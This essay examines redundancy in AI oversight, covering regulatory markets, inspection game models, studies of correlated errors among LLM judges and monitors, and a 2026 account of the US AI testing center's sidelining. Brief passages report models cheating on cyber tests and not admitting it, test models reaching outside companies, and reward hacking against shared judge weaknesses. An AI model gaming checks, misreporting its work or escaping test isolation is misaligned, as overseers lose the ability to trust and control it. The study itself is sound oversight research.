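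Ghaffarzadegan concludes that the results support two of Sagan's three hypotheses, common-mode error and shirking. Shirking caused waste and aggravated infiltration, but did not cause a backfire by itself. The support is limited because he chose the size of each effect without field data. His more useful finding is that the system no longer backfired when managers expanded their capacity to supervise guards along with the guard force. For AI, this would mean that a government that licenses more evaluators also needs more people to vet and supervise them.

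### One international body or several

The same trade-offs apply between countries. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) used the history of trade, climate and other treaties to compare a single global institution for AI with a patchwork of smaller ones.

One argument for a central body is that it would have more political power. The World Trade Organization became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with its rules. Without such an authority, institutions can work against each other, as when the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases. Another argument is that a central body would be cheaper to take part in. Small states and campaign groups struggle to attend meetings in many places, and separate organisations must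 each hire from the same small pool of machine learning experts.

However, central bodies are slow to create. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a tariff cut, while the trade talks that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months. AI could change a great deal in that time. A strong central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because the states that lead in AI may refuse to join if the rules are strict.

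The argument most relevant to redundancy is that a single institution is brittle. Lobbyists can capture one institution more cheaply than many, and a public failure of the world's main AI body could discredit later attempts. For a patchwork of institutions to fail as badly, all of them would have to break, or fail to adapt, at the same time. That is unlikely only if they have no shared dependencies. Cihon and colleagues point out that powerful actors can afford to send representatives to every forum and so may be able to capture a whole patchwork.

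They find that two other considerations can favour either a central body or separate institutions. A central body makes it easier to coordinate policy, but separate institutions sometimes organise themselves, as the many trade agreements did over decades before they merged into the WTO. Separate institutions also allow *forum shopping*, in which a state or company picks the venue that suits it. Developed countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners have used the same tactic to strengthen rules, and took the ban on landmines to a new forum when talks in the old one stalled.

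Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be better than a patchwork of separate institutions, and a badly designed one could be worse. They recommend watching whether existing institutions contradict one another, coordinate and fill gaps by themselves. Their evidence is a selection of historical cases, mostly about making rules. Testing a model is different work, and several institutes can do it at once without first agreeing on a treaty. Oversight could therefore combine common rules with more than one body to check compliance.

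### Licensed regulators in competition

Hadfield and Clark propose such a mixture in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), an idea they had outlined in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such a scheme would regulate.

Proponents of regulatory markets argue that governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI in detail, and that industry lacks the democratic authority. In their design, a government sets the outcomes that regulation must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, and requires every developer to buy the services of one of them. Private regulators devise their own methods and can impose requirements and collect fines. They compete on cost and efficiency, but are not supposed to compete on how well they protect the public,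 because each must show that it achieves the government's outcomes to keep its licence.

Hadfield and Clark apply this to the risk that someone might use an AI model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which developers must have contracts with licensed red-teaming companies. A panel of experts would assess whether each company's methods justify high confidence that a model does not help people who lack a state's resources make dangerous toxins. The panel would raise or refine its standard as the science improved.

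The design could also work across borders. In one example, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for fairness. Three examine the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels. One country might license all seven and another only the first six. A developer could then satisfy several governments through one regulator, while each government kept its own goals.

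If one of these regulators collapsed, its clients could move to others that already had licences, staff and methods. Provided those regulators had the capacity to take on the extra clients, the gap in oversight should be much shorter than if a government had to found a new agency. In principle, a regulatory market therefore offers more substitutability than most of today's arrangements, but it also makes it just as easy for clients to leave a regulator because it is strict.

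### How developers might choose the most lenient overseer

Private regulators have a reason to please the companies they watch, because those companies pay them. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator could win ten more clients, each paying $1 million a year, by being lenient, and that its licence is worth $50 million in future profits. Leniency is then profitable unless the government has at least a 20% chance each year of noticing and revoking the licence. If one regulator wins clients by being lenient, the others lose clients until they relax their standards too. Adding regulators would make this worse, because a developer would have more chances to find a lenient one.

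Hadfield and Clark recognise the danger and make the government responsible for preventing it. The government must measure outcomes itself instead of relying on the regulators' reports, for example by auditing random samples of bank transactions or by trying to break into drones that a regulator has approved. It must also be able to credibly threaten to suspend or revoke a regulator's licence. This requires several regulators of a reasonable size, because a government would hesitate to close one that covered most of the industry if no other could take over its clients. Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share and rules that make it cheaper for companies to switch regulators.

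Staff can also be too close to the industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that much of the necessary expertise is in AI companies, and that people who come from these companies may still have a financial interest in them. Its suggested safeguards include making staff sell such holdings, barring people who recently worked in the industry from a regulator's board, and capping the share of staff with an industry background.

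Outcomes are hardest to measure for the most serious risks. A government can count car accidents, but an AI-assisted biological attack may never happen under either a strict or a lenient regulator, so the absence of attacks does not distinguish the two. The government could instead plant known flaws in test models and see which regulators find them. This extends Hadfield and Clark's idea of stress tests and resembles the mock attacks that Bunn wanted to use.

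Another difficulty is that there may be too few developers. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies making a certain kind of AI can hardly support a competitive market of regulators. A small number of companies make the most advanced models, so the market might be weakest for the models that governments most want it to cover.

The supervisor would benefit, though, because it might watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and competitors would have a reason to expose one another's cheating. But Hadfield and Clark stress that the scheme fails if governments lack the will to supervise. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the US aviation regulator's oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX. A market of private regulators therefore moves the single point of failure to the licensing agency rather than removing it. If that agency lost its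 budget, the private regulators might all stay open, but they would start to lose clients for being strict.

### What remains when the regulator is weak or absent

Evolutionary game theory can model how such arrangements change over time. It assumes that developers and overseers copy whichever behaviour is working best, so more successful strategies spread. A small example with invented numbers shows how oversight can undermine itself.

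Suppose a developer saves 10 by skipping safety work and pays a penalty of 40 if an overseer catches it. An inspection catches an offender 80% of the time. Skipping the work is then profitable unless overseers inspect at least about 31% of developers, since 10 / (0.8 × 40) ≈ 0.31. Suppose also that each inspection costs an overseer 1 and that the government pays it 10 for every offender it catches. Inspecting is profitable only while more than 12.5% of developers skip safety work.

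When many developers cut corners, inspections are worthwhile and overseers do more of them. Developers then become careful, overseers find little and stop looking, and corner-cutting returns. On average over time, 12.5% of developers cut corners. Doubling the penalty to 80 does not change that average, because overseers can then deter developers with half as many inspections, and they reduce their inspections by half.

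Paying overseers a fixed fee per inspection would keep them working in quiet periods, but they could collect the fee and barely inspect anything. Planted flaws would help here too. If the government planted a flaw in one inspection in 20 and fined an overseer at least 25 for missing it, inspecting properly would be worth the cost to them even when every developer was behaving well.

Users and journalists can also punish developers. Suppose cutting corners saves a developer 10, and exposure in the press costs it 40 in lost customers. With no regulator, journalists would have to expose a quarter of offenders to make cutting corners unprofitable. If they exposed only 20%, the expected loss would be 8, which is too small to deter developers. A weak regulator that caught 10% of offenders would also fail by itself, with an expected penalty of 4. Together they would deter developers, because the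 combined expected loss of 12 exceeds the 10 saved.

This works only if users can recognise unsafe behaviour and switch to another provider. A company that has built its products around one AI model may not switch quickly, and if exposure does less harm to offenders, journalists must expose more of them to have the same effect.

The press may also depend on the regulator. If half of the journalists' exposures came from the regulator's published findings, abolishing the regulator or forbidding it to publish would halve the journalists' exposure rate to 10%. After abolition, the expected loss from cutting corners would fall from 12 to 4. A ban on publishing would leave the regulator's own penalties in place, but the expected loss would still drop to 8, low enough to make skipping safety work worthwhile again.

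## Experiments on duplicate watchers, human and machine

A second overseer adds less than the formulas predict if it checks less carefully because the first one is there, or if both miss the same faults. Experiments can measure both effects because the researcher knows where the faults are and can record which ones each overseer missed.

### People who know they have a partner

Psychologists use the term *social loafing* for the drop in effort that Sagan called shirking. Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, tested for it in two experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants did several tasks at once, including monitoring and cross-checking an automated process. Some monitored the process alone, and others shared the job with a partner. Some of those with a partner expected Cymek to judge only the team's result, while the rest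 expected feedback on their own performance.

People who expected only a team result cross-checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, two such partners found no more failures than one person working alone. People who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as those working alone, so their teams had an advantage over one person.

A 25% drop would not normally cancel the whole benefit of a second watcher. If a lone watcher finds 70% of failures, each partner finds 52.5%, and two independent partners together still find 77%. The advantage would vanish only if a lone watcher already found about 89% of failures or if the partners overlooked many of the same ones. The experiments may also have been too small to detect a modest advantage.

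A related Berlin experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, put 46 people in charge of a simulated chemical plant. Those who believed a crewmate was also watching cross-checked less and missed unexpected failures more often. Again, people kept checking when they expected individual feedback. Each of the three groups had only about 15 people, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

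The partners in these studies worked at the same time. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had partners work one after the other, searching images for rare targets much as radiologists do with mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs. When the second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks, there was no measurable loafing, and the pairs found more targets than individuals did but also raised more false alarms. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they searched for less time and raised fewer false alarms than the first inspectors, and the pairs still found more targets than individuals. With samples this small, the experiments could reliably detect only large differences between groups, so some loafing may have gone unnoticed.

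A partner's reputation can also affect how carefully people check. Cymek reviews a document-checking experiment in which second readers spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less so. An AI evaluator who reads a respected institute's clean report before testing might search less carefully for the same reason.

Results from professional settings are mixed. Cymek cites two aviation studies in which two-person teams noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals. Some mammography studies found that a second radiologist caught slightly more cancers, others found no difference, and one found that false alarms outweighed the gain. Most of these studies did not measure effort, so they cannot distinguish loafing from overlapping errors.

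In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked people to search circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected the boards. In her 2024 review, Cymek says recent research suggests that loafing also occurs in human–robot teams, and she notes that people who share a task with a machine reduce their effort more when their workload is high. Staff who review the output of an automated monitor may therefore be a weaker second check than they appear, especially when they are busy.

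Airports partly remedy screeners' tendency to miss rare targets by inserting fake threats into X-ray images, which makes threats less rare. Planted flaws could do the same for AI evaluators, and would also provide the individual feedback that restored teams' advantage in the 2018 study.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers have tested for the other loss, overlapping errors, in a setting where loafing is not a concern. In *N-version programming*, several teams independently write the same program, all the versions run, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method assumes that the versions fail independently.

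Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, then ran on one million more. Six versions never failed, and the other 21 succeeded on more than 99% of the tests.

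Two or more of the 27 versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the data that if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. Separating the programmers geographically did not prevent common faults, since the ones that Knight and Leveson examined first all involved versions from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers.

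The programs were short, all solved the same problem, and were written by students, most of whom had little professional experience. Proponents of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson concluded only that extra versions may add less reliability than they would if versions failed independently, not that they are useless.

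Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to five AI systems that write software, using 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

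Using programs from different AI systems helped little. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed exactly the same tests in 55% of pairs from different systems and 65% of pairs from the same system.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the group average would have been about 0.3, by calculation from the published figures. The worst program failed on 10,469 tests and the worst group on 419. Voting corrected failures unique to one program but not mistakes that two of the three shared. This limit resembles the floor in the beta-factor model.

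### Measuring shared mistakes between AI models

AI developers increasingly use language models to grade or monitor other models, so a single fault can affect both the model under test and its overseer. This is hard to measure because two accurate models often agree simply by being right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions.

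Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract this expected agreement. Their measure, called CAPA, is

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 when they agree completely. For multiple-choice questions with m options and models that are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂,

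chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would agree on 0.64 + 0.04 / 3 = 65.3% of questions, where the second term covers cases in which both pick the same wrong option. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it also reflects the models' confidence.

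Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The cause is unclear, but question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, removed the effect of accuracy differently. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models that erred independently could agree more often than random picking predicts. The measure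 also leaves out how often two models err on the same question.

Models from the same company agreed more often when they were wrong, but on Helm, sharing a company added only about two percentage points to this agreement. An increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added more than five. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

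### When models judge other models

Shared mistakes distort grading because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated stronger models, since a judge cannot give credit for a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. A developer that uses an older, trusted model to check a newer one would face this second problem.

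Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after adjustment for the judged models' accuracy. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The link between similar mistakes and higher scores is a correlation, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

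Panels of several judges are the usual remedy for one judge's bias. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven companies. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as correct. To work out how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used the formula

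effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With r = 0.39, nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. However many judges one adds at that correlation, the panel never exceeds 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when unanimous, the judges were wrong 9% of the time. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the panel's value to 1.9 votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same questions. Instructing the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

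Differences in question difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, could have produced this overlap without any deeper similarity between the judges, but they explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall on any of three sets of questions. Kohli roughly estimates, from pooled answers, that ten people would be worth four to six independent votes. Some of the models' "errors" are disagreements with a narrow human majority.

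Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeated the exercise with more recent models, which had to choose the better of two answers. The table gives their results for 400 general comparisons and, in the last column, for 300 comparisons from a safety data set. The open-weight models tested, which anybody can download, were small.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy of the majority, safety set |
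|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three and 3 Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The three leading models come from three different companies, yet all three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding the weaker open-weight models to the six stronger ones doubled the number of effective votes, because weak and strong models rarely made the same mistakes. The larger panel did best on the safety set, but the three leading models were still slightly better on the general set. Diversity therefore has to be weighed against competence, since a poor judge may be independent mainly because it makes mistakes that other judges don't.

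Models' errors are correlated in forecasting as well as in grading. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

### How to measure overlap between overseers

Different names, vendors or programming languages do not show that overseers err independently, so anyone who relies on several overseers has to measure how much their errors overlap. Suppose a government gives two evaluators the same 300 AI models, each with a planted flaw, and each evaluator misses 60. If their errors are independent, about 12 flaws should get past both. If 40 do, the pair misses 13% of the flaws instead of 4%.

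Comparing evaluators two at a time doesn't show how many flaws a group of three or more would all miss. Suppose each of three evaluators misses 20 flaws in 100, and each pair has eight misses in common. If every pair shares the same eight, all three evaluators miss those eight flaws. If each pair shares a different eight, with no overlap, there is no flaw that all three miss.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found this problem in real data. All of the 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% that their pairwise correlations predicted. That estimate depends on only 17 problems. A router or a vote that picks one of the models' answers cannot be right when every model is wrong, so the rate of total failure needs to be measured directly.

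When a developer trains a model to earn high scores from a panel of judges, the model may produce answers that exploit weaknesses the judges share. Judges that share few errors on ordinary exam questions may share more on these answers, so *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends measuring shared errors on answers that the trained model can actually produce.

This method cannot measure very rare joint failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence between programs that must almost never fail. If two evaluators never miss the same flaw in 300 trials, their rate of joint misses could still, at the 95% confidence level, be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a joint miss.

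### Budgets, legal powers and politics

In all these experiments, the researcher kept every watcher in place and recorded every finding. No participant lost funding for reporting too many faults, no company could refuse to be inspected, and a judge's vote counted automatically. None of the experiments removed a watcher and measured how long it took to replace them, so they provide evidence about redundancy but hardly any about substitutability.

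Political and commercial pressure can also make overseers fail together even when their tests fail independently. Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of flaws and their errors are independent, so both miss only 4%. If both need the developer's permission to publish, and the developer withholds it for one flaw in ten, the public never hears of 13.6% of the flaws. Comparing the evaluators' test results would not reveal this dependence.

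## What happened when AI evaluators were sidelined, paused or compromised

Real overseers lack the protection that participants had in the experiments. Between April and November 2026, the main US government unit for testing AI models lost two directors, its general permission to publish and part of its independence, but its staff kept testing models. Private evaluators had different problems that year, when models under test reached companies outside the test and one developer halted external cyber evaluations.

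### The American testing center under three names

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes how he also shifted its emphasis from standards for transparent and reliable models to American competitiveness and threats from foreign AI. The center remained responsible for testing, under voluntary agreements with developers, whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

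The larger changes came in 2026.

| Date | Event | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The White House removes the new director, Collin Burns, after four days | Leadership |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to early testing, and the announcement then disappears from the department's website | Access, publicity |
| June 2026 | Officials tell the center to stop publishing its assessments | Publication |
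| July 2026 | The center publishes an assessment of a Chinese model, and Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigns after three months | Publication, leadership |
| October 2026 | The center, now called CAISSI, faces the transfer of three senior officials to the White House | Independence |
| November 2026 | Associated Press reports that the center has no permanent head and reports informally to a White House office | Leadership, independence |

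Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. He moved across the country and gave up shares in Anthropic to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but White House officials worried about his ties to a company in dispute with the administration. After Fall also left, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The third name fits an executive order that Trump signed in September. The order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

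Officials presented the June restriction as temporary. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and others told the center to stop publishing assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI, according to sources in a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. Five months later the restriction still seemed to be in force. Cairncross may also have had a formal role in running the center. CNA relayed a report that Lutnick had invited him and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, to co-manage it around April. The three officials whom the administration planned to move in October would report to Cairncross and Kratsios.

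Much of this account comes from anonymous sources. But the directors' departures are public, and members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, so there is little doubt that they did stop. The motives are less certain. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

### Testing and access continued

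The Journal's sources said in June 2026 that the center was still testing advanced models, and two people familiar with its role told Transformer the same in July. Neither report gives numbers, so the staff could be testing fewer models than before or testing them less thoroughly.

The center's access to models had just improved. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024, and the agreements in May added the other three of the five major American developers. In the deleted announcement, a copy of which survives on a press-release service, CAISI put its total at more than 40 evaluations, including some of models the public had never seen. Developers often gave the center versions with weaker safeguards or none. These versions matter because testers can't tell from a refusal whether a model has the knowledge to answer a dangerous request.

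The White House had the announcement removed while officials finished the executive order, according to the Journal's sources. Removing a web page does not cancel an agreement, and none of these reports describes a developer withdrawing. But the arrangement became harder for outsiders to follow, because the public could not learn from the department's website in June which companies had agreed to what.

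The executive order may also have created a second tester inside the government. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order directed a new group to do work the center was already doing. If so, it made testing more redundant, even though publication became less redundant that same month. Analysts told the Journal that security agencies were unlikely to share findings with the public and other researchers as the civilian center had done. Two government teams testing in secret could protect the government from one team's mistakes, but nobody outside the government could compare their results.

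### Publication narrowed to foreign models and general guidance

Some of the center's work continued despite the order. On 17 July 2026, NIST (2026) published the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. It matched an OpenAI model from December 2025 in general abilities and an Anthropic model from February 2026 in cyberattack and defence. The center found the model's safeguards and security mixed.

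In November, Associated Press wrote that the center had "stopped publishing its research", which is too broad if taken literally. The public stopped getting the center's assessments of how safe American models were, but on 24 November the news section of NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment. The center also issued a set of practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models. NIST lists it under the center's third name, so it must postdate the June order.

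The evaluations that continued were also the easiest for others to replace. A university or a foreign institute can download GLM-5.2, test it and publish the results without asking Z.ai, but nobody can do that with an unreleased American model. The restriction therefore applied to assessments for which the center had privileged access and outsiders had the fewest alternatives.

The restriction also did not conflict with any of the center's listed duties. NIST's description of the center's mission includes leading unclassified evaluations, developing guidelines and working with other agencies, but not publishing the results of evaluations. An outsider who checked the center's performance against this list could conclude in good faith that it was still doing its whole job.

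American organisations took on some of the work. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, published DualChem, a chemistry test it had developed with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 advanced models, which typically answered about half of the questions correctly. The best scored 67%. Many models identified a question as potentially dangerous but answered it anyway.

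DualChem made new information about risk public while the center was largely silent, but it is a weak substitute for the center. Scale covered one field, which the government had chosen, and Scale's policy chief said the government must still analyse the results and decide what to do. Scale keeps the questions secret so that models cannot learn them in training, which makes the scores more trustworthy but prevents a rival evaluator from repeating the test. Scale also hopes to build similar tests for other fields, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the officials who restricted the center.

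Another part of NIST launched its own evaluation platform in July. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. A performance grade can help a buyer choose a model, but it doesn't replace an assessment of whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### Test results had little influence on decisions

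The center could never order a correction, so it depended on others to act on its findings. Two decisions in 2026 suggest that they rarely did. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed and later approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer found that the center played only a peripheral part in both.

In Anthropic's case, the center seems to have tested the model days before the company took it offline. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. No law required any of them, or the companies, to consider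 the center's results. Oversight requires both testing and correction, so better tests cannot make up for officials who ignore the results.

Nobody can say how these decisions would have gone if the center had kept Burns as director and retained its right to publish. It was already small and lacked legal powers before 2026. Published findings might have made it more awkward for officials to ignore the evidence, but officials might have ignored it even after publication. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would give the center a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

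OpenAI unexpectedly supported the center, calling for it to have more resources and responsibilities. A developer has practical reasons to defend a tester that it knows and that cannot block a release, especially if the alternative is security officials who might block one. OpenAI's support could help the center survive, but relying on it would be awkward if the center ever had to report something damaging about the company.

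### Did Britain's institute take over?

Britain's AISI is the obvious candidate to replace the American center. It is the larger of the two, and Transformer found its results, but none of the American center's, in developers' safety documents. It also continued to publish. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), published on 22 July, about a month after the American halt, describes AISI's tests of five advanced models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that AISI issued technical guidance in October on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models.

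AISI therefore continued to provide a government's view of American models, but it had been testing and publishing before June as well. Showing that it took over the American center's work would require evidence that it did something extra because the center had stopped publishing, such as adding a test or covering a model it would otherwise have skipped. The published results don't show this. The safety documents don't either, because Transformer reports no comparison with earlier ones, and the difference between the institutes may be much older than the June order. The British work is better evidence of existing redundancy than of substitution.

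Redundancy covers only the work both bodies were already doing. If the American center had planned to test 20 models and AISI had planned to test 12 of them, AISI would continue its work after the halt, but neither government would tell the public anything about the other eight.

The two budget comparisons given earlier, about eight times and almost six times in Britain's favour, differ because they count different American money. Associated Press used the center's regular allocation of $10 million a year, which implies about $80 million for AISI. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026 by including part of a $10 million loan from a federal modernisation fund, spread over two years. Almost six times that amount is somewhat less than $90 million, so both comparisons fit a British budget of $80–90 million. AISI has much more money on either basis, but that money funds research into what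 Britain wants to know.

### What a foreign institute cannot supply

The most immediate problem was access to models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, the second time within a month that the company had declined to submit a model. The White House had reportedly asked developers to hold back new models until the US government had tested them. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it still had some access.

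Even a short delay could push the end of a pre-release test past the release. Suppose the American tests take four weeks, AISI then needs another four, and the developer releases the model after six. AISI would finish two weeks after the launch. It could still warn the public, but the developer could no longer fix a flaw before anybody used the model.

If the reports are right, the US government restricted its own center and also limited the center's best substitute, AISI. AISI has its own budget, staff and minister, so an American budget cut would not affect it. But like the American center, it depends on American developers for models, and those companies have strong reasons to do what the White House asks.

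As part of the British government, AISI has influence there that the American center has lacked in its own. According to Transformer, AISI informs British regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister. But American officials have no duty to read AISI's findings, and Congress cannot question its director as it could the head of an American agency.

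Britain's institute also stands outside the American security system. The May 2026 agreements allowed for testing in classified settings, and experts from across the US government could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Some of the most serious questions about weapons may need secret information to answer, and the US government decides how much of it to share with allies. According to NIST, the American center also has an agreement to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy, which Britain's institute has no obvious reason to do.

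The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding and have carried out joint tests. Cooperation would make a handover easier, since each knows something of the other's methods, but it also makes their errors more alike. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, gave the Associated Press an example of a mistake evaluators could share. A test that checks only whether an AI agent booked the right flight will pass an agent that did something harmful along the way. If both institutes used such a test, AISI could replace every missing American result and still overlook the same problem.

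### When several developers share an evaluator

Private evaluators can lose their role in oversight because of their own tests. A test of dangerous abilities is supposed to run in isolation, so that the model's actions affect nothing outside it. In 2026, Meta and Google each identified a test in which a model had reached outside companies, and both traced the test to work with the same evaluation firm, Irregular.

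The loss of isolation exposed companies that had not agreed to take part. It made the tests less informative, because results meant to describe behaviour in a closed setting now partly described behaviour in the outside world. It also gave developers a good reason to suspend further tests, which could interrupt oversight even if the evaluator's findings were accurate.

Irregular's connection with both incidents does not show that the firm was at fault, or that its tests were riskier than other firms'. An evaluator that runs a large share of the tests will be involved in a large share of the incidents. If one firm ran half of all outside cyber tests, there would be a one-in-four chance that two unrelated incidents both involved it.

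The incidents show that developers may depend on the same evaluator, which readers could easily miss in a list of developers and their evaluators. If two developers each announce that an outside expert has tested their models, a reader might count two independent checks. But if both used the same firm, a weakness in its methods can affect both checks.

Suppose an evaluation firm has a 10% chance each year of having to suspend its work. If two developers use different firms and the suspensions are independent, the chance that both lose their outside tests in the same year is 1%. If they use the same firm, the chance is 10%. The average number of interruptions is the same either way, but with a shared firm they happen together, when neither developer's tests can make up for the other's.

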